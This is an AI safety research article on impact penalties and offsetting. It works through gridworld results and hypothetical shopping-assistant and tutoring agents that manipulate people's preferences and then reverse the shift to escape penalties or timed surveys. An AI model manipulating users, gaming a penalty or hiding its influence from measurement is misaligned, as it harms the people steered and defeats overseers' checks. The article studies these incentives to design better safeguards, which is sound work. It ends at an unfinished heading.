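# Offsetting and reversal incentives under penalties on human preference change

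## Impact penalties, baselines and how offsetting arises

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from some reference condition. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties in the 2010s to guard against damage that nobody had thought to forbid explicitly. The reference condition can cover people as well as objects, so designers can also penalize a system for changing what a person wants. A known weakness of such penalties is that the system can reduce them by undoing its own earlier effects, which researchers call offsetting. Offsetting a change in preferences can take two forms. In a reversal, the system shifts a preference for gain and later steers it back. In cancelling, it undoes a preference shift that its own helpful action caused.

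### Why charge a system for changing a preference

Most researchers who study these penalties work with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, chooses actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to favour the behaviour that brings the largest total. The length of time this total covers matters a great deal when the actions affect people.

Suppose a music service gives its recommender one point for every track a listener finishes. The listener has broad tastes and finishes six tracks in ten. Someone with a narrow taste for one well-stocked genre would finish nine in ten. Suppose also that heavily promoting that genre for 100 tracks would give the broad listener this narrow taste, but that the listener would finish only four in ten of the promoted tracks. Over 100 tracks, promotion earns 40 points, against 60 for leaving the listener alone. Over 1,000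 tracks, it earns 850 points (40 during the promotion and 810 afterwards), against 600. Nobody told the recommender to change anyone's taste, but doing so earns more points once the period is long enough for the higher completion rate to make up for the points lost during the promotion.

Almost every useful service changes people's preferences at least slightly, so a flat ban on changing them would rule out almost every useful service. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make a parallel point about physical effects in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*. An agent forbidden to make any irreversible change could never make an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. A penalty discourages unnecessary changes but still allows necessary ones when the reward is large enough. Micah Carroll and colleagues later applied the idea to recommender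 systems by penalizing a simulated recommender for the preference shifts it induced.

### Reward minus a penalty

To write such a charge down, one treats the preference as part of the state of the world. The state at time t, written sₜ, then includes the furniture in the room, the tracks in the catalogue and a variable uₜ for what the person wants. In the music example uₜ might be the share of listening time that the person would like to give to jazz. A preference shift is a movement of that variable over time. In the general form that Krakovna and her colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

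rₜ − β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here rₜ is the task reward, and s′ₜ is the baseline state to which the actual state is compared. The deviation measure d gives the size of the gap between the two states, and β sets how much that gap counts against the reward. A designer concerned only with preferences could let d be the absolute difference |uₜ − u′ₜ|.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed an earlier objective of the same form, the task's utility minus a scaling factor times a penalty for impact. They capped the task's utility but not the penalty, so that no success could outweigh an enormous disturbance. A designer might start with a scaling factor so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. But they warned that the useful range could be narrow or missing, and that a single further reduction could take the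 AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous.

The baseline usually depends on a do-nothing action. In a gridworld, a toy environment of squares on a board, that action is to stay put. Doing nothing is harder to define elsewhere. Armstrong and Levinstein define it as the AI never having been turned on. They imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it, so that "the AI stayed off" is a real possibility to which one can assign probabilities. A recommender has no obvious do-nothing action, since showing a listener an empty page is also a choice about what to show.

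Three baselines recur in the literature, and they can differ widely. Suppose a listener wanted jazz 30 per cent of the time when the recommender started, and would by now want it 40 per cent of the time without the recommender. The listener actually wants jazz 75 per cent of the time, and the latest recommendation raised that figure from 70, so the three baselines are 30, 40 and 70 per cent.

| Baseline | What the designers compare the present state with | Jazz share in that state | Deviation |
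|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the moment the agent started | 30 | 45 |
| Initial inaction | The state that would hold now had the agent never acted | 40 | 35 |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would hold had the agent skipped only its latest action | 70 | 5 |

A penalty can also push the agent to interfere with changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of sushi on a conveyor belt, moving towards a person who will eat it. Under the starting-state baseline, the sushi being eaten counts as a change, so an agent with an unrelated task has a reason to take it off the belt. Similarly, when a listener is tiring of jazz for their own reasons, a recommender under this baseline has a reason to keep them liking it as much as they did at the start.

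*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined interference exactly. With the task reward set to zero, the agent receives only the part of its reward that concerns side effects. An interference incentive exists if some course of action then scores higher from the initial state than the default course, such as doing nothing. The paper proves that its own method, with an initial inaction baseline, creates no interference incentive in any deterministic environment.

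The same test can fail to detect offsetting, because an agent with no task reward does nothing and so has nothing to undo. The incentive to offset appears only after the agent has done what its designers asked.

### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

The best-known statement of the problem is a thought experiment in *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The entry uses a penalty much like the one above. Its baseline is the predicted outcome of a fixed policy of doing nothing, and it penalizes any other policy in proportion to the expected distance between that policy's outcome and the baseline. In the thought experiment, a very capable AI is asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible.

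Suppose sixty million people die each year, ten million of them from cancer. Annual deaths stay at sixty million if the AI does nothing, and fall to fifty million if it delivers the cure and stops there. That fall is a departure from the do-nothing world, so it adds to the penalty. Once the AI has delivered the cure, it can improve its score only by reducing the penalty, and one way to do that is to make sure ten million other people die. The entry describes the AI as taking offsetting actions that hold the world's annual death statistics constant. Offsetting reduces the penalty whether the measure covers deaths alone or millions of variables including deaths, provided the compensating deaths do not add more to the penalty through the other variables than they remove by restoring the death count.

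Another case from the same entry comes closer to preference change. Programmers who have watched their AI carry out a task will behave differently afterwards than if it had sat idle, and that difference also counts as impact. The AI can remove the difference by editing the programmers so that they act as they would have if it had done nothing. Arbital lists this among incentives towards stasis rather than under offsetting, but the mechanism is the same, because the AI lowers its penalty by reversing a change that its own work caused in people. The AI's only motive for manipulating the programmers is the penalty, since the task doesn't require it.

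The obvious fix, exempting every consequence of completing the task, could also exempt harmful effects. Arbital gives the example of an order to paint every car pink. People noticing that their cars are pink is a consequence of completing the task, and should be exempt. But if the paint consists of self-replicating machines, their spread across the countryside is also a consequence. To exempt the first and penalize the second, the designers have to specify which effects are acceptable. Penalizing impact in general was appealing because it seemed to make this unnecessary.

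Taylor and three co-authors (2016) raised a similar objection to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal in the technical report *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their example, an AI is told to build a house for its operator with low impact. The operator would ordinarily live in the finished house for years, which would affect the local economy and the operator's career, and each effect would add to the penalty. The AI might therefore score better by building the house and keeping the operator out. They thought the proposal's main fault was that it cannot separate the intended consequences of success from unintended side effects, and they expected this to matter most for large aims such as curing cancer.

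*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) credits Armstrong and Levinstein with the baseline that makes offsetting possible, the world in which the AI never ran, though they do not describe offsetting themselves. They do note that low impact might rule out any success at all, since even the news that an AI had done something could spread and alter economic policy or the course of AI research. One of their remedies also removes some of the incentive to offset, although they did not propose it for that purpose. Suppose the AI gives advice on shares, and its owners agree that if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that the advice was good. The designers then compare the world with the AI's advice and that announcement to a world with a random lucky tip and the same announcement. The owners are rich in both, so their wealth adds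 nothing to the penalty and the AI has no reason to take it away. This requires naming the desired result in advance, and it protects only what the announcement covers.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In 2018, Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind built a small gridworld in which a learning agent faces this choice. A vase sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the vase reaches the end of the belt, it falls off and breaks. The agent earns 50 points for pushing the vase off the belt, which it does by stepping into the vase's square. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. A separate score, hidden from the agent, reflects what the designers care about. It is 50 if the vase is whole at the end of the episode and 0 if it is broken.

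The agent was a tabular Q-learner, a simple reinforcement learning program that keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation. The researchers computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. One penalty, in the spirit of Armstrong and Levinstein, added up the differences in the positions of the agent and the vase between the actual state and the baseline. The other main candidate was the researchers' own, relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent could still bring about from its current state, compared with the baseline.

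Under the distance penalty with the initial inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, and put the vase back on the belt to break. The hidden score was 0. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have fallen off the end and broken, so a broken vase carried no penalty. The researchers called this behaviour overcompensation. Adjusting β did not help, because above a certain value the agent stopped touching the vase and it fell off by itself. All the penalties with a starting-state baseline kept the vase whole, as did relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline in the form they tested. The scores in these cases settled just under 50 because the agent still made occasional random moves.

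That form left out discounting, and the researchers predicted that restoring it could also bring back the behaviour. A discounted measure multiplies a state's reachability by a factor γ below 1 for each step needed to get there, so more distant states count as less reachable. In the 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues tested a wider set of combinations of baselines and measures over 20 training runs with different random seeds. They added the stepwise inaction baseline and attainable utility, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues that compares how well the agent could do on a range of other reward functions. With the initial inaction baseline, the discounted measures produced a scaled performance of 0, meaning that the agent had put the vase back. The agent did not put it back with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline.

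A three-state example in their appendix shows where the difference comes from. The vase is on the belt, safe on the floor, or broken. The agent can move it from the belt to the floor or break it once it is on the floor, and a broken vase stays broken. Relative reachability measures how much less reachable each state is from the actual state than from the baseline, counts any increase as zero (known as truncation), and adds up the results. If the vase is safe and the baseline is the broken vase, the agent needs one step to reach the broken state, so that state has reachability γ from the actual state and 1 from the baseline. No other state is harder to reach than from the baseline. The deviation is therefore 1 − γ, and the agent incurs a penalty of β(1 − γ) at every step for as long as the vase stays whole.

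With γ at 0.99 and β at 10, the penalty is 0.1 points per step. If 18 steps remain, the agent loses 1.8 points by leaving the vase alone and nothing further by smashing it at once. It has already received its 50 points, so it destroys the vase it was meant to save to avoid losing 1.8. In the sketch, moving reduces the reward by a small amount m, and with T steps left the agent breaks the vase whenever m is less than Tβ(1 − γ). In the gridworld itself m is zero, so the agent has an incentive to break the vase whenever any steps remain.

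The same sketch applies to the other combinations. Krakovna and colleagues work through several of them, and the entries for absolute differences and the stepwise baseline follow from the same definitions.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Charge per step, vase safe | Charge per step, vase broken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Distance between states | β × distance | 0 | Vase goes back |
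| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | β(1 − γ) | 0 | Vase goes back |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | 0 | 0 | Vase stays safe |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute differences | β | 0 | Vase goes back |
| Starting state | Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | β | β(1 + γ) | Vase stays safe |
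| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | 0 | β once, then 0 | Vase stays safe |

Undiscounted, truncated relative reachability avoids offsetting. With γ equal to 1, the measure depends only on whether the agent can reach a state, however many steps that takes. The agent can always reach a room with a broken vase from one with a whole vase, so rescuing the vase makes no state unreachable and creates no penalty to offset. Truncation is also needed, because the rescue keeps a room with a whole vase reachable when it would have become unreachable had the agent done nothing. A measure of absolute differences penalizes that gain as much as a loss, and in the 2019 tests the undiscounted measure with absolute differences did lead the agent to put the vase back.

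Applying this solution to preferences would remove the incentive to offset only by removing the penalty on manipulation. If the agent could in principle restore a person's old taste, that taste still counts as reachable, so an undiscounted measure does not penalize the shift.

These early results come from a program with a lookup table on a small board. They show that the objective creates the incentive and that even a very simple learner will find and act on it, but they don't estimate how often a large modern system would do so. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna recalled that in the first version of the environment the agent moved the vase on and off the belt repeatedly, collecting the reward each time. The fix was to arrange the belt so that the agent could no longer catch up with the vase after putting it back. Krakovna called this a bit of a hack and had grown less keen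 on the test by then, because the reward function was poorly designed to begin with.

### When undoing pays

Two features of the vase world do the damage. The agent keeps its reward once the designers have paid it, and the penalty goes on until the agent undoes the effect. A short inequality shows how they combine. Suppose an effect adds d to the deviation, T steps remain, undoing the effect costs c in effort, and undoing it also forfeits an amount L of task reward. Leaving discounting of the reward aside, the agent gains by undoing the effect when

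β · d · T > c + L

With a one-time reward, L is zero. The left side grows with the number of steps remaining, so the inequality will hold in any long enough episode unless undoing the change takes a lot of effort.

L depends on how the designers reward the task. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) proposed a reward of 1 for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue. Breaking the vase then forfeits T points, and the agent gains by it only if βd is greater than 1 + c/T. But if βd is greater than 1, the penalty for each step with the vase intact exceeds the reward, and the agent has no reason to rescue the vase. So at any value of β low enough for the agent to rescue the vase, it also has reason not to break it afterwards.

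The left side of the inequality depends on the penalty continuing. If the agent is penalized only once, when the effect occurs, reversing the effect later does not reduce the total penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the agent this way in the vase world. After the rescue, doing nothing would leave the vase whole on the floor, so the baseline is now a whole vase, and breaking it would be a deviation.

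Krakovna's explanation of the vase case changed between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 Krakovna emphasized the deviation measure, particularly symmetric distances, which penalize preventing an event as much as causing it. By 2019 the emphasis was on the baseline. Krakovna's slides from February of that year, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), associate the inaction baseline with offsetting and list the absence of an offsetting incentive among the properties a good measure should have. By 2020 Krakovna blamed the task reward. Each explanation is sound as far as it goes, since changing any one of the deviation measure, the baseline or the task reward will save the vase. These changes have different drawbacks, and Krakovna reconsidered offsetting because of a case in which the agent ought to undo its own work.

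### The vase and the open door

In the door example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door of a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind gets in and knocks over a vase. Closing the door on the way out is offsetting by the definition above, because it undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier action. It is also what the owner would want.

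The initial inaction baseline handles this well. Had the agent never acted, the door would be shut and the vase upright, so the agent has a reason to restore that state before it leaves. The stepwise inaction baseline gives it no such reason, even with an inaction rollout, which is a forecast of what follows from a given state if the agent does nothing. When the agent opens the door, the forecast shows the vase breaking, and the agent receives the same penalty for this whether or not it later shuts the door. One step later, the open door is part of the baseline and the vase will break by default, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. The 2020 post adds a version with a life at stake, in which a car has accelerated towards a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. Braking would offset the acceleration, but the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake.

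Krakovna concludes that whether offsetting an effect is desirable depends on whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent's task in the vase example is to take the vase off the belt, so it shouldn't put the vase back. Offsetting is useful when the agent opens the door to go to the store, because opening the door is only a means of getting there and the user wants it closed afterward. A baseline that prevents all offsetting also prevents this useful kind. Krakovna therefore prefers to let the penalty encourage undoing effects in general and to rely on the task reward to protect the results that should last.

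The arrangement depends on a reward that covers everything worth keeping, and Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, doubted that designers could write one. People want a cure for cancer because of what the cured will go on to do with their lives, and no designer can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that it was difficult, was unsure whether it was feasible, and thought the reward might need information about human preferences. In some cases it is easy to tell which effects to keep. An agent that pollutes a river while building a nuclear power station should clean up the river and leave the station standing.

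A changed preference is often harder to classify. Suppose a tutoring system teaches a student Italian, and over the year the student comes to love the language and starts to think of moving to Rome. If the school rewards the system only for examination marks, the love of Italian is a by-product of the lessons, like the open door. A penalty on preference change then gives the system a reason to put the student off Italian after the examination, even though the student might well consider that love the best result of the course.

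## Manipulating a person and then steering them back

Some AI systems gain when a person's preferences change, and an impact penalty is one way to discourage them from manipulating people. But if designers compute the penalty only at the end of a period, a system can manipulate someone for most of that period and then steer them back in time to avoid the penalty.

### Ten weeks with a shopping assistant

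Suppose an AI assistant recommends groceries to a customer for ten weeks. Let u be the strength, from 0 to 10, of the customer's preference for an expensive brand. The assistant can immediately raise u by m = 2 points and hold it there by hiding cheaper products and showing only flattering reviews. The customer then spends more, which earns the assistant g = 3 extra points of reward each week the shift lasts. In the tenth week, the assistant can steer the customer back, for example by showing critical reviews. It then loses that week's 3 extra points, plus another c = 1 for the effort of steering.

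The penalty uses the initial inaction baseline, so if the customer's liking for the brand would have drifted from 4 to 5 over the ten weeks anyway, the assistant has to bring it back to 5, not 4.

Under an end-state charge, the designers compute the penalty once, at the end of the period. With a penalty weight β of 10, the assistant can choose between three plans:

- Leaving the customer alone earns 0.
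- Shifting the customer and leaving them shifted earns 10 × 3 − 10 × 2 = 10.
- Shifting the customer and restoring them in week ten earns 9 × 3 − 1 = 26.

Over a period of T steps, a lasting shift earns Tg − βm and a reversal earns (T − 1)g − c. Restoring the customer therefore beats leaving them shifted when

βm > g + c

and the reversal beats leaving the customer alone when

(T − 1)g > c

The weight β does not appear in the second condition, so no penalty, however heavy, deters the plan while that condition holds.

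| β | Leave alone | Shift and stay | Shift and restore | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28 | 26 | Shift and stay |
| 2 | 0 | 26 | 26 | Tie |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 26 | Shift and restore |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 26 | Shift and restore |
| 100 | 0 | −170 | 26 | Shift and restore |

Below a weight of 2, the assistant shifts the customer and leaves them that way. Between 2 and 15, manipulation would benefit the assistant even if it could not steer the customer back, but restoring them benefits it more. Above 15, the assistant manipulates the customer only because it can restore them afterwards.

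When β rises from 1 to 10, the customer ends the ten weeks at the baseline, but the assistant still manipulates the customer for nine of those weeks, and its total falls only from 28 to 26. A designer who checked only the customer's final preferences could easily conclude that the penalty had stopped the manipulation.

An end-state charge also deters less as the period gets longer, because the charge is fixed while the gains accumulate. If the assistant cannot steer the customer back, a weight of 15 is enough to remove its profit over ten weeks, but over a year the weight would have to be 78. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after leaving it. The system in the proof maximizes the reward that the person would give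 at each moment. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then over a long enough period every optimal plan includes causing the change. A single charge at the end would not alter this, since the accumulated gains would eventually exceed it, and a system that can reverse the change would avoid the charge altogether.

### Charging for every week of the shift

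A running charge penalizes the assistant at every step for as long as the deviation lasts. The assistant now earns 3 points and loses 20 in each week that the customer stays shifted, so ten such weeks total −170 points. Steering the customer back in week ten improves the total only to −154. Even a one-week manipulation loses 18 points, so the best plan is to leave the customer alone.

With steady gains, a reversal is never the best plan under a running charge. If g is greater than βm, each shifted week adds to the total, so the assistant has no reason to end the shift. If g is less than βm, each shifted week reduces the total, so the assistant has no reason to begin. The threshold for β is g/m, here 1.5, regardless of the period's length.

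*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty that adds up over the time steps. Its simulated users interact with the recommender for ten steps, and the recommender gains engagement at each one. When the recommender learned over all ten steps, the penalty cut its engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28 and kept users closer both to their initial preferences and to those they would have developed with a random recommender. This result fits the arithmetic, although the researchers did not set out to test whether a recommender would steer users away and back.

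A running charge also comes closer to what many people would mean by influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences a person if the person's preferences at any point differ from what they would have been had the system done nothing. By that definition, nine weeks of manipulation count as influence even if the customer ends up at the baseline.

A penalty applied at every step can still work as an end-state charge. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied penalties based on the distance between states and proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the formula for the penalty at each step, which is the discounted deviation after the agent's action minus the deviation before it. Without discounting, the shopping assistant would lose 20 points when it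 shifts the customer, lose nothing while the shift lasts, and regain the 20 points when it steers the customer back. The totals are the same as under the end-state charge. Griffin and colleagues found that their penalties prevented side effects in several gridworlds while allowing the agent to complete its task. The final state shows lasting damage, such as a broken vase, but not a manipulation that the agent has already reversed.

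### Gains that arrive all at once

Some gains arrive all at once, and the agent keeps them whatever happens next. The customer might sign a year's contract, buy a washing machine or leave a five-star rating. Suppose the assistant gets a one-off gain of G = 30 points when the customer signs, and the customer will sign only while shifted. Under the running charge, the assistant shifts the customer, gains 30 points, loses 20 to the charge that week and loses 1 to steering them back the following week, for a net gain of 30 − 20 − 1 = 9. If it left the customer shifted for all ten weeks, its net loss would be 170.

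The plan pays when

G > βm + c

Once the customer has signed, steering them back is worthwhile whenever the penalties for the remaining weeks would total more than c. In the example, one remaining week is enough.

| Type of gain | Charge | Shift and stay | Shift and restore | When reversal beats leaving the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 3 a week | End-state | 10 | 26 | (T − 1)g > c |
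| Steady, 3 a week | Running | −170 | −154 | Only if g > βm, and staying then pays better |
| One-off, 30 | End-state | 10 | 29 | G > c |
| One-off, 30 | Running | −170 | 9 | G > βm + c |

A running penalty can deter the one-off plan, but its weight has to be at least 14.5, nearly ten times the weight needed when gains are steady. To set it, the designers have to know the largest single gain a brief shift could bring. A weight that high also discourages useful services. Good recommendations that happened to move a customer's tastes by 2 points would have to produce a gain of more than 29 points a week to be worth making.

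The assistant can also repeat the plan. If the customer decides every other week whether to place a large order, the assistant can shift them before each decision and restore them afterwards, earning 9 points each time and 45 over the ten weeks. Under a running penalty, the assistant may therefore replace one long manipulation with several short ones, timed for when the person has something to sign or buy.

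A running charge protects much better against slow changes of taste or political opinion than against a passing urge to buy. Suppose the assistant needs two weeks to build up the shift and two to remove it, so that the deviation is 1, then 2, then 1, then 0. The charges total 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, and with an effort of 1 the assistant loses 11 points.

Another remedy is to change how the task is rewarded, as Krakovna proposed for the vase in 2020. Here, the assistant would receive 3 points for each week in which the customer still wants the contract, instead of 30 points for the signature. The gain is then steady, and any weight above 1.5 deters the manipulation under a running charge. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that rewards of this kind give an agent a reason to prevent anyone from shutting it down, because it goes on earning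 them after it has finished its task.

A hard limit, unlike a penalty, cannot be outweighed by a large reward. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget for the total divergence between a person's expected preferences and a baseline, summed over all steps, and a cap on the divergence at any one step. In the shopping example, nine weeks at a deviation of 2 would use 18 units of the budget, and a single week would use 2. A budget of 5 would rule out the nine-week plan but allow two one-week manipulations and no more. A cap below 2 would rule out all of them. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so an agent could still cover the whole permitted distance in one step. They do not specify the size of either limit, and they report no experiment.

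### Changing the assumptions

The shopping example assumes that the shift lasts until the assistant removes it, but it might fade on its own. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an AI that can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later exposure at +100. From the third exposure on, the AI's total score is positive. Bob returns to his original outlook as soon as the AI does nothing for a step, so the AI could easily escape an end-state penalty on his outlook by stopping one step before the end.

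A slower fade gives a similar result. Suppose the customer's shift halves in each week that the assistant leaves them alone, and the weekly gain halves with it. Under the end-state charge with β at 10, the best such plan for the assistant is to stop after week eight. It earns 26.25 points, is charged 5 for the half-point of deviation that remains, and keeps 21.25. This is less than the 26 points it would earn by steering the customer back, but its records would contain no attempt to do so. Under the running charge with a one-off gain, the charges on a fading shift add up to almost 40, so the assistant has a reason to steer the customer back quickly instead of waiting.

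Steering someone back may also fail, and how reliably anyone can do it is an empirical question. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the assistant has only one attempt, in week ten, the reversal earns (T − 1)g − c − (1 − p)βm under the end-state charge. This now depends on the weight β, so a heavy enough penalty deters the plan, but the weight needed rises as the assistant gets better at steering people. With a success rate of 90 per cent, β has to exceed 130. If the assistant starts a week earlier and allows itself a second attempt, β has to exceed 1,145.

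Failure matters more under the running charge, because each failed attempt adds another week of deviation. If the one-off gain is 30 and the assistant tries every week until it succeeds, the plan yields a net gain only if each attempt has more than about a 70 per cent chance of success.

A running charge also requires the designers to know the customer's preferences every week. Suppose they instead survey the customer in weeks five and ten, and the assistant knows the dates. It can shift the customer's preferences for four weeks, restore them for the survey, and repeat this before the second survey. Each round earns 12 − 1 = 11 points, or 22 in total, and the designers find no deviation. Even with a survey every second week, the assistant earns 10 points. In general, if the designers measure preferences every k weeks on known dates, the assistant gains from a reversal when (k − 1)g > c.

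Unpredictable survey dates work much better. If the designers survey the customer in a random one-sixth of weeks, the expected charge for each shifted week is about 3.3 points, slightly more than the 3 points the week earns. This deters steady manipulation at the original weight of 10, but it does little to deter manipulation to get the signature, because the gain of 30 far exceeds the expected charge of 3.3.

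Researchers often measure an agent's effects only at the end of an episode. For example, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes experiments in a grid world where an agent can create and destroy living cells. The side-effect score compares the final positions of the green cells with where they would have been had they evolved naturally. An agent that destroyed a pattern and rebuilt it would get the same score as one that never touched it. The researchers use this score to evaluate agents, not to reward them, so it gives agents no incentive to rebuild anything. That incentive would arise if designers turned such a score into a penalty.

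Finally, the agent may discount the future, giving less weight to rewards and penalties the later they arrive. Suppose each week counts for 90 per cent as much as the week before. The end-state penalty then shrinks relative to the gains, because it comes last and most of the gains come earlier. If the assistant cannot steer the customer back, the weight needed to deter a lasting shift rises from 15 to about 25. The choice between restoring the customer and leaving them shifted does not change, because the two plans differ only in week ten. Discounting also does not change the condition for steady gains under a running penalty, because each week's penalty arrives with that week's gain.

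With the distance-based penalty and the same discount rate, the assistant would lose 18 points when it shifts the customer's preferences and then gain 2 points for each further week the shift lasts.

### Reversals that nobody planned

In the shopping example, the agent plans the reversal from the first week. A reversal can also become attractive only after the shift has happened. Naiff and Goel describe two ways this can occur: the agent may not have considered its impact when it acted, or another incentive may have outweighed the penalty at the time. In both cases, the initial inaction baseline now gives the agent a reason to undo as much of the shift as it can.

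Suppose the assistant shifts the customer in week one, when there is no penalty, and the designers introduce a running charge after week five. Leaving the customer shifted would cost 17 points a week, or 85 over the remaining five weeks. Steering them back costs 1. What the assistant earned in the first five weeks plays no part in the decision, because it keeps those points in either case. With r weeks left, restoring the customer pays when

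r(βm − g) > c

From the outside, this looks much like a planned reversal, but preventing the assistant from ever steering a customer back would have opposite effects in the two cases. Under an end-state penalty with a weight above 15, the restriction makes a planned manipulation no longer worthwhile, so the assistant leaves the customer alone. If the assistant has already shifted the customer, the restriction leaves the customer with the unwanted preference.

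Late reversals can also do harm that the penalty does not measure. Naiff and Goel warn against undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. By week five the customer might have paid for the expensive brand's loyalty scheme or persuaded the rest of the household to switch. Restoring the customer's old taste brings u back to its baseline without refunding that money. Naiff and Goel are less worried about offsetting over a short period and consider some of it desirable.

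### The experimental evidence

No published experiment appears to have tested reversal on simulated or real users. The argument that a penalty would cause it is theoretical, with support from experiments that each tested part of the pattern.

There is good evidence that a simple learner will shift people's preferences for later gain. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a recommender that shows simulated users 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users who see articles from the opposing side gradually become more attached to their own side and so more likely to click on articles that agree with them. The recommender learned to exploit this effect to get more clicks. The researchers built a simplified version of the effect into the simulation, so the result is about what a recommender will learn,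 not how real readers behave. The recommender faced no penalty for shifting its users' preferences and had no incentive to steer them back.

Experiments show that a conversation can shift people's preferences. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent about a financial or emotional decision. Those who talked to a manipulative agent lowered their rating of the best option and raised their rating of harmful ones. They judged the manipulative agents about as personalized, sound and informative as the others, so people may not notice the manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly uses shifts in belief as a short-term measure of whether a warning display protects users from a manipulative chatbot. If researchers measure people only before and after a conversation,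 an agent that manipulated them and then steered them back before the second measurement would appear harmless.

Evidence on whether an agent will collect a reward and then undo its effects comes only from objects such as the vase, where the reward arrives all at once, as the signature does. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300, and none saved the vase under the initial inaction baseline with discounted relative reachability. This result is less discouraging for preferences, because the designers of a shopping assistant want it to leave the customer's preferences alone, whereas an agent that does nothing in the vase world fails.

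A direct test on simulated users would not be hard to build. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* suggests comparing what a recommender learns with what it would have learned if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. To look for planned reversals, researchers could train two recommenders under the same end-state penalty and allow only one to steer users back. They would have to record preferences at every step and set the penalty's weight high enough to outweigh any gain from a lasting shift. If the derivation is right, only the recommender that can steer users back will manipulate them.

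## Cancelling the changes that helpful actions cause

The shopping assistant shifts a customer's preferences because the shift increases its reward. A penalty on preference change can also give an agent a reason to steer someone back when the shift was only a by-product of helpful work and did not increase the agent's reward. In that case, the agent has not manipulated anyone until the penalty gives it a reason to.

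### A tutor that discourages its student

The Italian tutoring system from the earlier example earns 50 points when its student passes the exam. Its lessons also raise the student's liking for Italian 1 point above the initial inaction baseline, which here is how much the student would have liked Italian without the tutor. For twenty weeks after the exam, the designers apply a running penalty with a weight β of 2. The tutor can bring the liking back down, perhaps by telling the student that they have no ear for languages, but it loses 3 points for the effort.

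If the tutor leaves the new interest alone, it loses 2 points in each of the twenty weeks and ends with 50 − 40 = 10. If it discourages the student after one penalized week, it ends with 50 − 2 − 3 = 45.

Let δ be the size of the by-product shift, T the number of charged weeks, k the number of weeks that pass before the tutor acts, and c the cost of discouraging the student. The tutor gains by cancelling when

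βδ(T − k) > c

The same condition holds in the vase experiment, where the agent also keeps its reward after undoing the effect. That experiment is therefore closer evidence for cancelling than for planned reversal.

Here too, the incentive grows with the length of the charging period.

| Charged weeks | Leave the interest alone | Discourage after one week | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 45 | Leave alone |
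| 3 | 44 | 45 | Discourage |
| 20 | 10 | 45 | Discourage |
| 40 | −30 | 45 | Discourage |
| 200 | −350 | 45 | Discourage |

When the penalty applies for more than 25 weeks, the tutor gains from teaching only because it can undo part of the effect by discouraging the student. Without that option, it would do better not to teach at all.

Changing β does not help much. Over twenty weeks, the tutor leaves the student's interest alone only if β is below about 0.16. A weight that small does little to deter manipulation, since an agent could hold a preference a full point away from the baseline for all twenty weeks and lose only about 3 points. Between 0.16 and 47, the tutor teaches the student and then discourages them. Above 47 it does not teach, whereas in the shopping example a heavy enough running penalty stopped the manipulation.

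Switching to an end-state charge removes the tutor's incentive to discourage the student only if the weight is low. At a weight of 2, the tutor would lose 2 points once if it didn't discourage the student and 3 points if it did. But to deter a lasting manipulation as strongly as the running charge does, the designers would have to raise the weight to 40. The tutor would then discourage the student just before the end and keep 47 points instead of 10.

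### The purpose, a welcome consequence or an incidental effect

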